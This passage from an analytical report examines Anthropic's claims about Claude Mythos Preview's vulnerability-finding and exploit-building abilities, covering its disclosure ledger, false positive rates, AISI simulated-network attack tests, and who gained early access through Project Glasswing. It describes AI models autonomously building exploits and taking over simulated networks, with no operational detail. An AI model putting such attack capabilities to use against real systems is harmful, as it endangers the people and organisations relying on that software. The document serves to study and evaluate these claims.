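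Anthropic was slow to open these commitments at first. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found 27 opened entries in June and ten unopened entries past the 90-day deadline. Another 168 were due within a month, but Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August. Extensions and the 45-day wait after a patch could explain some of the delay. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information, but anyone can check his counts against the public ledger.

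*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that, by September, 202 of the ledger's 2,736 entries described fixed flaws and named their projects. The ledger had grown to 7,349 entries by 2 November. Anthropic did not say how many it had opened, but its list of public CVE records covered 91 separate findings, and other opened findings have no CVE. Because Anthropic's rules largely prevent it from removing opened entries, the total was probably still at least 200, or about 3 per cent of the ledger. This low share is not suspicious in itself, because more than half of the entries had been on the ledger for less than about two months and most of their deadlines had not arrived.

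### What a fingerprint cannot prove

An unopened commitment proves almost nothing about its contents. Carlini and colleagues noted that the files behind their fingerprints could be empty. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the fingerprint was calculated or published, so an outsider can be sure only that Anthropic had the report by the day the fingerprint became public.

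Opening a commitment shows that the developer has not changed its severity rating since committing to it, but not that the rating was right. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they may have reasons to play down its flaws.

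A commitment also cannot show that a flaw was new. Garrity found 18 opened entries for flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, the security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic may have found such flaws independently, which would still be evidence of its model's skill, but users gained little from the later reports.

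The number of fingerprints can overstate the number of flaws, because two fingerprints may describe the same flaw. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates of its own findings. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, which outsiders could hardly have made while the entries were sealed.

The rules leave out failed attempts, which is the most important omission for a capability claim. A developer could run its model 1,000 times, find ten flaws and commit to those ten without mentioning the other 990 runs. Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries visible, so it cannot quietly delete a bad finding after committing to it. But the ledger lists only about a fifth as many findings as Claude has flagged, and it does not record searches that found nothing. A fingerprint also cannot show whether the model found the flaw alone or an expert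 did most of the work.

### Is secrecy still worth it?

Filippo Valsorda, who once led security for Google's programming language Go, thinks embargoes have lost much of their value. Maintainers used to owe finders a prompt reply and public credit because finders offered knowledge of the flaw and time to fix it before attackers found out, both of which were scarce. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that neither is scarce now that AI models can find flaws and attackers can ask their own models to find the same ones. The hard part now is working out which of a model's many findings are real, and an unknown finder's report is no easier to assess than the output of a maintainer's own model.

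This view would save maintainers work, and Valsorda is a maintainer himself. His organisation, Geomys, maintains Go software for paying companies. But the burden on maintainers is real. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), another maintainer described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using AI. This summer curl, a program that countless devices use to transfer data, stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month.

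Valsorda's argument depends on attackers having models nearly as good as the finder's. In June he expected openly available models to catch up within one to three months. If those models have caught up, AI developers also have a weaker excuse for withholding evidence, because attackers could discover most of the details themselves.

However, his point about sorting real flaws from false ones also supports secrecy. An attacker whose model produces 1,000 possible flaws has to work out which ones matter. A confirmed report spares the attacker that work, and an AI model can then help turn the flaw into an attack. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could build exploits for some patched flaws from little more than each flaw's CVE number and a pointer to the code change that fixed it.

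InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who likewise argues that AI agents can build exploits from public clues. Open-source projects are particularly exposed because they often write their fixes in public, where attackers can see them before users receive the update. This makes embargoes harder to keep and leaks more damaging. Madhavapeddy proposes patching and releasing faster.

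Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, defends a slower process. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override the need for people who trust one another to coordinate the response. Red Hat has a stake in this, because distributors like it often hear about flaws under embargo and can have patches ready for their customers on release day. But those customers include hospitals and banks that cannot write patches themselves.

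The PHP case partly supports each side. Wiz independently found the same flaw as Calif, so attackers might soon have found it too. But two days after the release, dozens of experts still knew of no successful attack. Either attackers had not found the flaws during the 81 days or they had used them without anyone noticing.

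## Did Anthropic exaggerate what Claude Mythos Preview could do?

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too good at attacking software. That claim has probably had more outside testing than any other capability claim. A government institute, security companies and the maintainers of scanned software have published results, and Anthropic has released its own figures in stages.

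In its launch statement, Anthropic said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The evidence is much stronger for exploiting vulnerabilities than for finding them, and Anthropic's overstatements were mostly about finding them. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building exploits, at least against targets that nobody was defending. It also found a very large number of flaws, but other models might have found many of them with the same budget.

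### What Anthropic claimed in April

In its launch statement, Anthropic said it had used the model to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues were more careful in a technical post published the same day. They reached "thousands" by assuming that the remaining reports would hold up as well as the 198 that contractors had reviewed by then, and said that this was not certain. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of the reviewed cases and came within one level of it in 98 per cent.

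Quinn reports in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the website Tom's Hardware pointed to this extrapolation and called the model's "super-hacker" image little more than a sales pitch. But estimating a total from a sample is a normal method, and Carlini and colleagues explained what they had done. The launch statement was at fault because it presented the estimate as a fact to a much wider audience.

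The search was simple. Anthropic's researchers put a copy of the model in a sealed environment with a program's source code and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and then asked another copy whether each reported bug was real and interesting. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

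Another launch example was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that plays and converts video. According to the launch statement, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic wrote in its technical post, but not in the launch statement, that the flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit.

Carlini and colleagues compared how well Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, could build working exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more. The researchers noted in a footnote that the target lacked Firefox's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser. The 181 exploits would therefore not have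 been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer, but the gap between the models is still very large.

A second test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash that each model could cause. Opus 4.6 reached the third of five levels once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top level, complete control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. The post also reported that the model found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor but could not build a working exploit for it.

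Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's biggest worry in its own testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. But the first figure in the launch statement was the number of flaws found. That count, in the thousands, was weaker evidence of a leap in capability than a comparison of exploit rates, though it is easier to put in a headline.

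### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic had promised a public report within 90 days and published an update after 45, on 22 May. Here are its figures for open-source software, with the rate at each stage.

| Stage | Flaws | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged a possible flaw | 23,019 | |
| Mythos Preview rated it high or critical | 6,202 | 27% of those flagged |
| Reviewers checked it | 1,752 | 28% of those rated high or critical |
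| Reviewers judged it real | 1,587 | 90.6% of those checked |
| Reviewers confirmed it as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% of those checked |

To estimate how many of the 6,202 flaws were truly serious, Anthropic applied the last rate to all of them:

6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

This estimate is the "nearly 3,900" in the update. If Anthropic had picked the 1,752 flaws at random, the estimate would very probably be within about 120 of the true number. Anthropic did not say in the update how it picked them, and Carlini and colleagues had written in April that the most severe findings went to human reviewers first.

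That order would push the estimate up. A flaw the model rates critical still counts as serious if a reviewer lowers it by one level, but a flaw rated high does not. If reviewers saw most of the critical flaws early, the 4,450 they had yet to check would be less likely to count as serious after review. But the estimate also leaves out nearly 17,000 flaws the model had rated medium or low, and reviewers might have raised some of those ratings.

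The total number of serious flaws would be large even if the checked sample were badly biased. If only 40 per cent of the unchecked flaws were serious, the total would be about 2,900. If only about one in five were, it would still reach 2,000. Anthropic's claim of "thousands" in April was therefore probably right, although the company did not yet have the evidence for it.

The assumption behind that projection was wrong, however. In April, reviewers had changed the model's severity rating, up or down, in 11 per cent of the first 198 reports. By May, they had lowered 31 per cent of the real flaws that the model rated high or critical to medium or below. The first reports had probably been unusually clear-cut. Carlini and colleagues had also projected more than a thousand critical flaws, but that figure can't be checked against the May update, which counted high and critical flaws together.

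Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, but this figure does not belong in the same sequence, because 175 of those flaws were reported without outside review and only the model had rated their severity. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 (14 per cent). Anthropic said this was because most deadlines were still far off, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle.

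In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) called it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. His suspicion was reasonable, but later figures partly support Anthropic's explanation. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws of all severities that Anthropic had reported, or 6 per cent. By 2 November, they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12 per cent. The share doubled while the number of reports tripled, but it is still low.

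Garrity's September article for VulnCheck made Mythos Preview's record look worse than it was. Garrity divided the 202 fixed flaws on Anthropic's public ledger by all 26,153 candidates and got 0.8 per cent. But a candidate is any crash or suspected flaw the model has produced, and nobody had yet checked most of them, so the unchecked ones were not evidence for or against the model.

Garrity also pointed out that the ledger contained more withdrawn findings than fixed ones, and doubted Anthropic's claim that more than 90 per cent of the checked findings were real. But withdrawal is weak evidence of a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the report gives it a new fingerprint. Garrity has a stronger complaint about the number of flaws that maintainers had patched, which Anthropic's dashboard listed as 421 and its ledger as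 202.

### What counts as a real flaw?

By November, reviewers had checked 6,376 findings from all of Anthropic's models and judged 94.2 per cent of them real. The rate had stayed high as the sample grew. But Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else has already reported it, or if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because the faulty code is almost impossible to reach. Anthropic discloses this and calls the number of patches a more reliable guide to impact.

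A batch of reports to curl, the data-transfer program, shows how much the definition matters. In November Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The service had rated one as medium and the rest as low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes what the maintainers made of them:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no effect on security;
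- 3 were not bugs at all;
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

Of the reports, 91 per cent identified a real problem, but only 11 per cent identified a vulnerability. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought the reports were of high quality but classed problems as vulnerabilities far too readily. Curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, which accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic does not appear to say which model the service uses, so the result may not apply to Mythos Preview.

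How often a model is wrong also depends on the type of flaw. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory-handling errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically, and had no false positives in FFmpeg. Many other flaws, such as a missing check on who may read a file, do not cause a crash that a tool can detect, and a model is more likely to be wrong about them.

Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner, had a false positive rate of about 30 per cent across its products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. That figure covers Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber together, so it doesn't show how Mythos Preview did alone. The rate fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. The company still found 75 bugs, compared with its usual five to ten a month, and most security teams would think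 that well worth the false alarms.

### Was it better at finding flaws than other models?

After Mythos Preview came out, the number of serious flaws that companies published in their own products rose sharply. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 large organisations. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May.

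Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, did not treat this as proof of a better model. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free usage for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI was paying for similar work. A company that searches four times as hard may find more than three times as many flaws with the model it already had. Separating the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity.

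The best-known comparison on real software also came from curl. The Linux Foundation offered Stenberg access to Mythos Preview, but he never received it, and someone else ran the scan for him. The report of 6 May covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl up 2026 summary* that the curl team spent hours on the five and accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives that described documented behaviour, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, nearly all genuine.

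Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "so far was primarily marketing". Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months and had found about a dozen published vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that those tools had found the easier bugs first, and that Mythos Preview might do better on other software. His income comes from companies that pay for curl support, so he has no obvious stake in which AI model is best.

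Later discoveries count against the common defence of the model, that curl had almost nothing left to find. Within weeks of the scan, the project had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication and expected to pass thirty for the year by midsummer. By November, the total for 2026 was 81. The single Mythos Preview scan that Stenberg had results from clearly missed a lot, although some of those flaws may be in newer code and the people who found them could search many times.

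Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. This is the strongest evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because the software and the team were the same. In its account, Anthropic does not say whether Mozilla spent the same amount of money and time on both searches.

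### AISLE's test with small models

AISLE, a start-up that sells a system for finding and fixing flaws, published the most influential challenge to Anthropic, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort gave the code containing some of Anthropic's showcase flaws to eight small, cheap models that anyone can download or rent. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including the smallest model, which cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder, and only one of the eight fully worked it out.

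These models had a far easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort gave them the faulty function by itself, with notes on where its data came from, whereas Mythos Preview had to search whole projects. He acknowledged this limit but argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search in the same way.

A reader, Chase Brower, then suggested giving the models the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE tried this with six models, three times each. The models had reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty version, and they still reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired version. If one function in a hundred had a flaw and the models behaved the same way everywhere, a scan of 100 functions would raise about 67 alarms, only one of them real. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, since repaired code looks unusually like faulty code, but somebody would still have to check which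 alarms were real.

Fort took the result as support for his argument that the surrounding system matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system and uses models from several developers, so that argument is also its sales pitch. AISLE's own record, which he puts at more than 180 published vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025, supports his position better. *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a later post by Fort, counted three published FreeBSD flaws each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. Those counts are very small, and both companies may have had other flaws under embargo.

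Schneier and several other well-known sceptics quoted AISLE's test, according to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*. Most of them had nothing to sell, but much of their evidence came from AISLE, which competes with Anthropic for security work.

### How well could it attack?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that sells nothing, tested Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 per cent of its expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any puzzle at that level a year earlier.

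AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems.

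Neither network had defenders or security software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI said it therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The result is more worrying for a small hospital with old software and nobody monitoring its network than for a large bank.

AISI soon tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, this difference is weak evidence that one model is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

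The two versions of Mythos Preview caused much confusion. Some people who said it was no better than GPT-5.5 had seen results for the earlier version, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5, because both scored close to full marks.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. It drew a trend line through the scores of models since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of it each new model was. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing partners used was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview was very probably ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

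This is good evidence, but it is not fully independent of Anthropic. Epoch AI says that four tests account for much of the jump. Anthropic created one of them, SCONE-Bench, and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The fourth, AISI's simulated networks, had no such connection. ExploitBench's creators published the full record of every model's runs except those of the Mythos Preview version that partners used. There is no sign that anyone biased these tests, and AISI's results are consistent with those of the other three.

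The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, said that the latest models' performance was in line with long-term trends rather than a sudden jump. Its example was a software engineering test, however, and a model can follow the trend in software engineering while exceeding the trend in building exploits. AISI had found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded this trend. It could not yet say whether this was a one-off or the start of faster progress.

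### What the May update left out

Anthropic's update of 22 May had a section on evidence from partners and outside testers. All the evidence in it was favourable, although less favourable results were available in several cases.

| What the update reported | What it left out |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks | The networks had no active defenders, and the model succeeded in six and three attempts out of ten |
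| XBOW, which sells AI-based security testing, called the model a "significant step up" | XBOW also found that it was less good at validating exploits and sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings |
| Cloudflare considered its false positive rate better than that of human testers | Palo Alto Networks had reported about 30 per cent false positives across several models |
| Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox | Curl's maintainers had confirmed one, of low severity |

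Anthropic could defend each omission. For example, Palo Alto Networks' figure mixed several models, and curl is only one project. But all four omissions made the model look better, as Milgrom's theory of a salesman who has time to report only a few facts would predict. Readers had to look up the original sources to find what was left out.

The update's largest number, more than ten thousand serious flaws in partners' software, was the hardest to check. It came from the partners' reports, and Anthropic did not say whether the partners or the model had rated the flaws' severity. If the model had, and outside reviewers confirmed its ratings at the same rate as in open-source software, about 6,200 of the flaws would still count as serious. The partners know their code well, and few companies want to exaggerate how many flaws it has. But the partners had also received free use of the model, and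 several sell security products.

Further down, the update promoted Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner. It said that customers had used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The product looks fast compared with the 75 patches for serious open-source flaws. Anthropic itself explained most of the difference by noting that businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. But it gave no severity ratings or outside review for the 2,100, even though it had just shown how much such a review can change a total.

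However, Anthropic published its reviewers' corrections and admitted that Mythos Preview was adding to the load on an "already-overloaded security ecosystem", which a company that only wanted to sell would not have done.

### Which criticisms did Anthropic answer?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was among the first to warn against accepting the April claims at face value. She and other critics wanted to know how the model compared with existing tools, how often it was wrong and how much human work went into its results. Davi Ottenheimer, a security executive, looked for answers in the system card. In his flyingpenguin post *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, he complained that only seven of the card's 244 pages covered hacking, and that it gave no baseline for comparison and never mentioned fuzzers, which are programs that feed random data to software until it crashes. Fuzzers have found many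 thousands of flaws without any AI model.

Some of the answers were already in Carlini and colleagues' technical post, and others came later.

| Criticism | What Anthropic has published | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | Comparisons with Opus 4.6, on launch day | Whether older models or fuzzers would find as many new flaws for the same money |
| No false positive rate | Results for 1,752 serious findings in May and for 6,376 of all severities by November | How many of the "real" findings were new and worth fixing |
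| Hidden human labour | A description of the search, which needed almost no human help after the first prompt, and of the review by six outside firms | How many hours the reviewers worked and what they cost |
| Too few details and patches | A public ledger, and 629 patches by November | What the partners' ten thousand flaws were |

The question about labour matters most to a buyer. Anthropic's figure of less than $20,000 for OpenBSD covers running the model but not paying the people who checked the results. Cisco, another Glasswing partner, warned that an AI model makes convincing claims that are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". A hospital that cannot afford reviewers would get much less from such a model than Mozilla did. Anthropic has come to rely less on outside review than its April post implied. By November it had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports, or 63 per cent,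 to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for this.

Anthropic has given clearer comparisons for newer models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, says that the model is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as building exploits but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test on open-source projects, Mythos 5 caused a crash in 80 per cent of cases, Mythos Preview in 76.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 61.5 per cent. On CyScenarioBench, where a model must carry out a whole attack, the three models scored 36.7, 29.2 and 16.6 per cent respectively. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 was much larger, in proportion, for complete attacks than for causing a crash, the step closest to finding a flaw.

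## Who gains when a developer chooses which firms get its strongest security model first?

XBOW, Cloudflare and Mozilla, whose results Anthropic cited in May, had all used Claude Mythos Preview while most of their competitors could not. This early access is a safety measure, because the makers of important software can fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. It is also worth money, because a security company with the best model may find flaws that its rivals miss and can advertise its access. Cycode, which sells tools for securing code, announced that it had joined a later Anthropic access scheme.

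The developer benefits as well, because its partners learn to work with its model and can vouch for it to everyone else.

### What Project Glasswing offered

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners in April. Four were large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), two were chipmakers (Nvidia and Broadcom) and three sold networking or security products (Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that it did not name. Members were to use the model to protect their own software and open-source projects.

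The promised $100 million in free usage comes to about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so members. Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. The input price is twice what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Cyber. A company that has spent months building its security work around a free model has good reason to start paying for it.

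In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose, but it favours large suppliers. A small hospital would benefit mainly when its software suppliers fixed flaws in their products.

Anthropic did not name these members either, but the Financial Times reported that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Without a full list, readers of a security company's praise for the model may not know that Anthropic gave the company access.

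In April, Tech Brew (2026) reported that a Discord group had got into Mythos Preview without permission, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had no access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

### OpenAI let people apply

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relied more on applications for access. When OpenAI launched Daybreak in May, anyone could fill in a short form to request a scan of their code, according to Gizmodo.

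OpenAI gave only approved defenders of critical infrastructure access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive model at that time. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. A company without GPT-5.5-Cyber was therefore at less of a disadvantage than one without Mythos Preview.

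Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach in October, when it opened three levels of access to applicants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| | Project Glasswing, from April | OpenAI's Trusted Access, in May | Anthropic's programme, from October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Mostly organisations that Anthropic chose; open-source maintainers could apply | Individuals and organisations that apply and pass checks | Individuals and organisations that apply and pass checks |
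| What they gain | A model well ahead of Anthropic's public ones | Fewer refusals from models of similar ability | Mythos models, and fewer refusals at higher levels |
| Who gets the most | Members | Approved defenders of critical infrastructure | Organisations that test vital systems such as power grids |

Existing Glasswing members move to the highest of Anthropic's three access levels. New applicants for that level must show that they are authorised to test vital systems and explain what they cannot do with less access. The US government helps review their applications. The first partners, which Anthropic chose in the spring, may therefore have a lasting advantage.

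### What the partners sell and own

Most of the launch partners have some commercial reason to praise Mythos Preview or to warn about AI attacks, but the reasons differ.

| Partner's interest | Examples | How to read its statements |
|---|---|---|
| Sells security products | Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; also Amazon, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft | It gains from fear of attacks, whichever model is best |
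| Has invested in Anthropic, or agreed to | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia | It gains when Anthropic becomes more valuable |
| Sells access to Anthropic's models | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through their cloud services | It earns money when customers use the model |
| Competes with Anthropic | Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with models of their own | Its praise costs it something, and its criticism may help it |
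| Maintains software that the model scans | Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation's projects | It knows which flaws are real but may prefer to play them down |

Google appears in every row, so nobody can infer much from its interests alone. Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion.

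An investor can still cause trouble for the company it backs. Amazon was an investor in Anthropic, a launch partner and a seller of its models. In June the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models after a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly helped to alarm officials (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

The Decoder reported that Cisco and CrowdStrike worked with both Anthropic and OpenAI. That gives them less reason to favour one developer's model, but they still profit if customers think AI attacks are a serious threat. Cisco's security chief, Anthony Grieco, praised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's May announcement, but said the real value lay in the "enterprise-ready framework we wrap around it". Cisco had also warned that unreviewed output from AI models was worthless. Both statements may be right, but they also suit Cisco's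 interest in selling products built around a model.

Snyk, which sells code-scanning tools, gave OpenAI a more alarming quotation. Its chief innovation officer, Manoj Nair, said that attackers were "already weaponizing frontier models" and called the partnership "a strategic necessity". Nothing in the announcement let readers check the first statement, and the second promoted Snyk's product as well as OpenAI's.

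We can infer little about the first weeks of Glasswing from partners' silence, because their confidentiality terms would have made a disappointing result harder to publish. According to teiss, Anthropic only started telling partners in May that they could generally disclose their involvement.

The commercial ties grew closer in August, when Anthropic said it was working with partners to build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into the security products they sell (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). A partner that praises the model may now have a commercial interest in doing so, because the model may be part of its own product.

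Such a partner also needs Anthropic's continued permission. Under the October rules, Anthropic must approve each product or service separately and can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The rules do not forbid criticism, and Cisco and Palo Alto Networks both published unflattering findings while they were members. But a smaller company whose main product runs on Mythos might be more cautious about publishing such findings.

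### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

A study by Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, offers a way to judge early access without relying on partners' accounts. It uses public records of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026, including 720 that appear only in China's national database. The firms with access are the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, plus IBM, which joined in May.

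Mosk needed to know how many flaws these firms would have published without Mythos Preview. Other large Western firms were a poor comparison after June because some might have been among the unnamed new members. Chinese firms could not have joined, since Anthropic had barred companies under Chinese control from all its models in September 2025. Many of them also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

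The main comparison covers 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but they publish so few flaws in the international system that adding them made almost no difference.

Mosk's method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In simplified notation, the equation is

log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access

where

- N is the number of flaws published in a firm's products that month;
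- "firm" allows for the fact that some firms always publish more than others;
- "month" allows for anything that affects all firms at once;
- "access" is 1 once a selected firm has the model, and 0 otherwise;
- β (beta) measures the change that goes with access.

The estimate of β was 0.784. Undoing the logarithm gives e^0.784 ≈ 2.19, so the selected firms' disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to those of the Chinese firms. The average selected firm had previously published 29 flaws a month, and the increase was about 36 a month.

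| Outcome | Estimated change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published, relative to Chinese firms | Up about 120% | 95% interval of roughly 40% to 240% |
| Flaws published, relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms | Up about 40% | Weaker evidence, from April and May only |
| High-impact flaws published, relative to Chinese firms | Up about 150% | Clear increase |
| Time to fix flaws reported by outsiders | No slower | A slowdown of more than about 13% is unlikely |
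| Share of flaws exploited within a month, relative to Chinese firms | Down 0.9 percentage points from 1.4% | Mosk calls the fall suggestive |
| Number of flaws exploited, relative to the 26 firms | No clear change | Attacks probably did not double, but could have risen or fallen moderately |

The increase included serious bugs as well as minor ones. The number of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled, as did the number of complex mistakes that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on what each user is allowed to do.

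Mosk also looked for signs that something else had caused the rise. The two groups had not clearly diverged before the selected firms got the model. Repeating the analysis with a made-up launch date a year earlier showed no effect. Tighter disclosure rules in China could have produced a false result, but Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after April than before.

The evidence on repairs comes from 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to software makers. The makers had fixed and disclosed all of them. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws in partners' software by late May, most of them unpublished, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 firms. So a long queue of unfixed flaws could have formed without appearing in the study.

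### Why a smaller share of flaws led to attacks

The share of exploited flaws could have fallen even if defenders prevented no attacks. Suppose firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4 per cent. The firms then get a better model and publish another 1,800 flaws that nobody exploits. Attackers have still exploited 14 flaws, but the share has fallen to 0.5 per cent.

This seems to be roughly what happened. Both before and after the launch, the selected firms published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Most of the fall came from zero-days that attackers were already using when the firms published them, and the number of these zero-days did not clearly change either.

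Mosk points out that any benefit might take longer to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of that summer's zero-days before April. The extra disclosures did not produce an obvious wave of attacks, which is reassuring because every patch gives attackers a clue about the flaw it fixes. But the study provides no evidence yet that Glasswing reduced the number of attacks.

### Did outside researchers lose their work?

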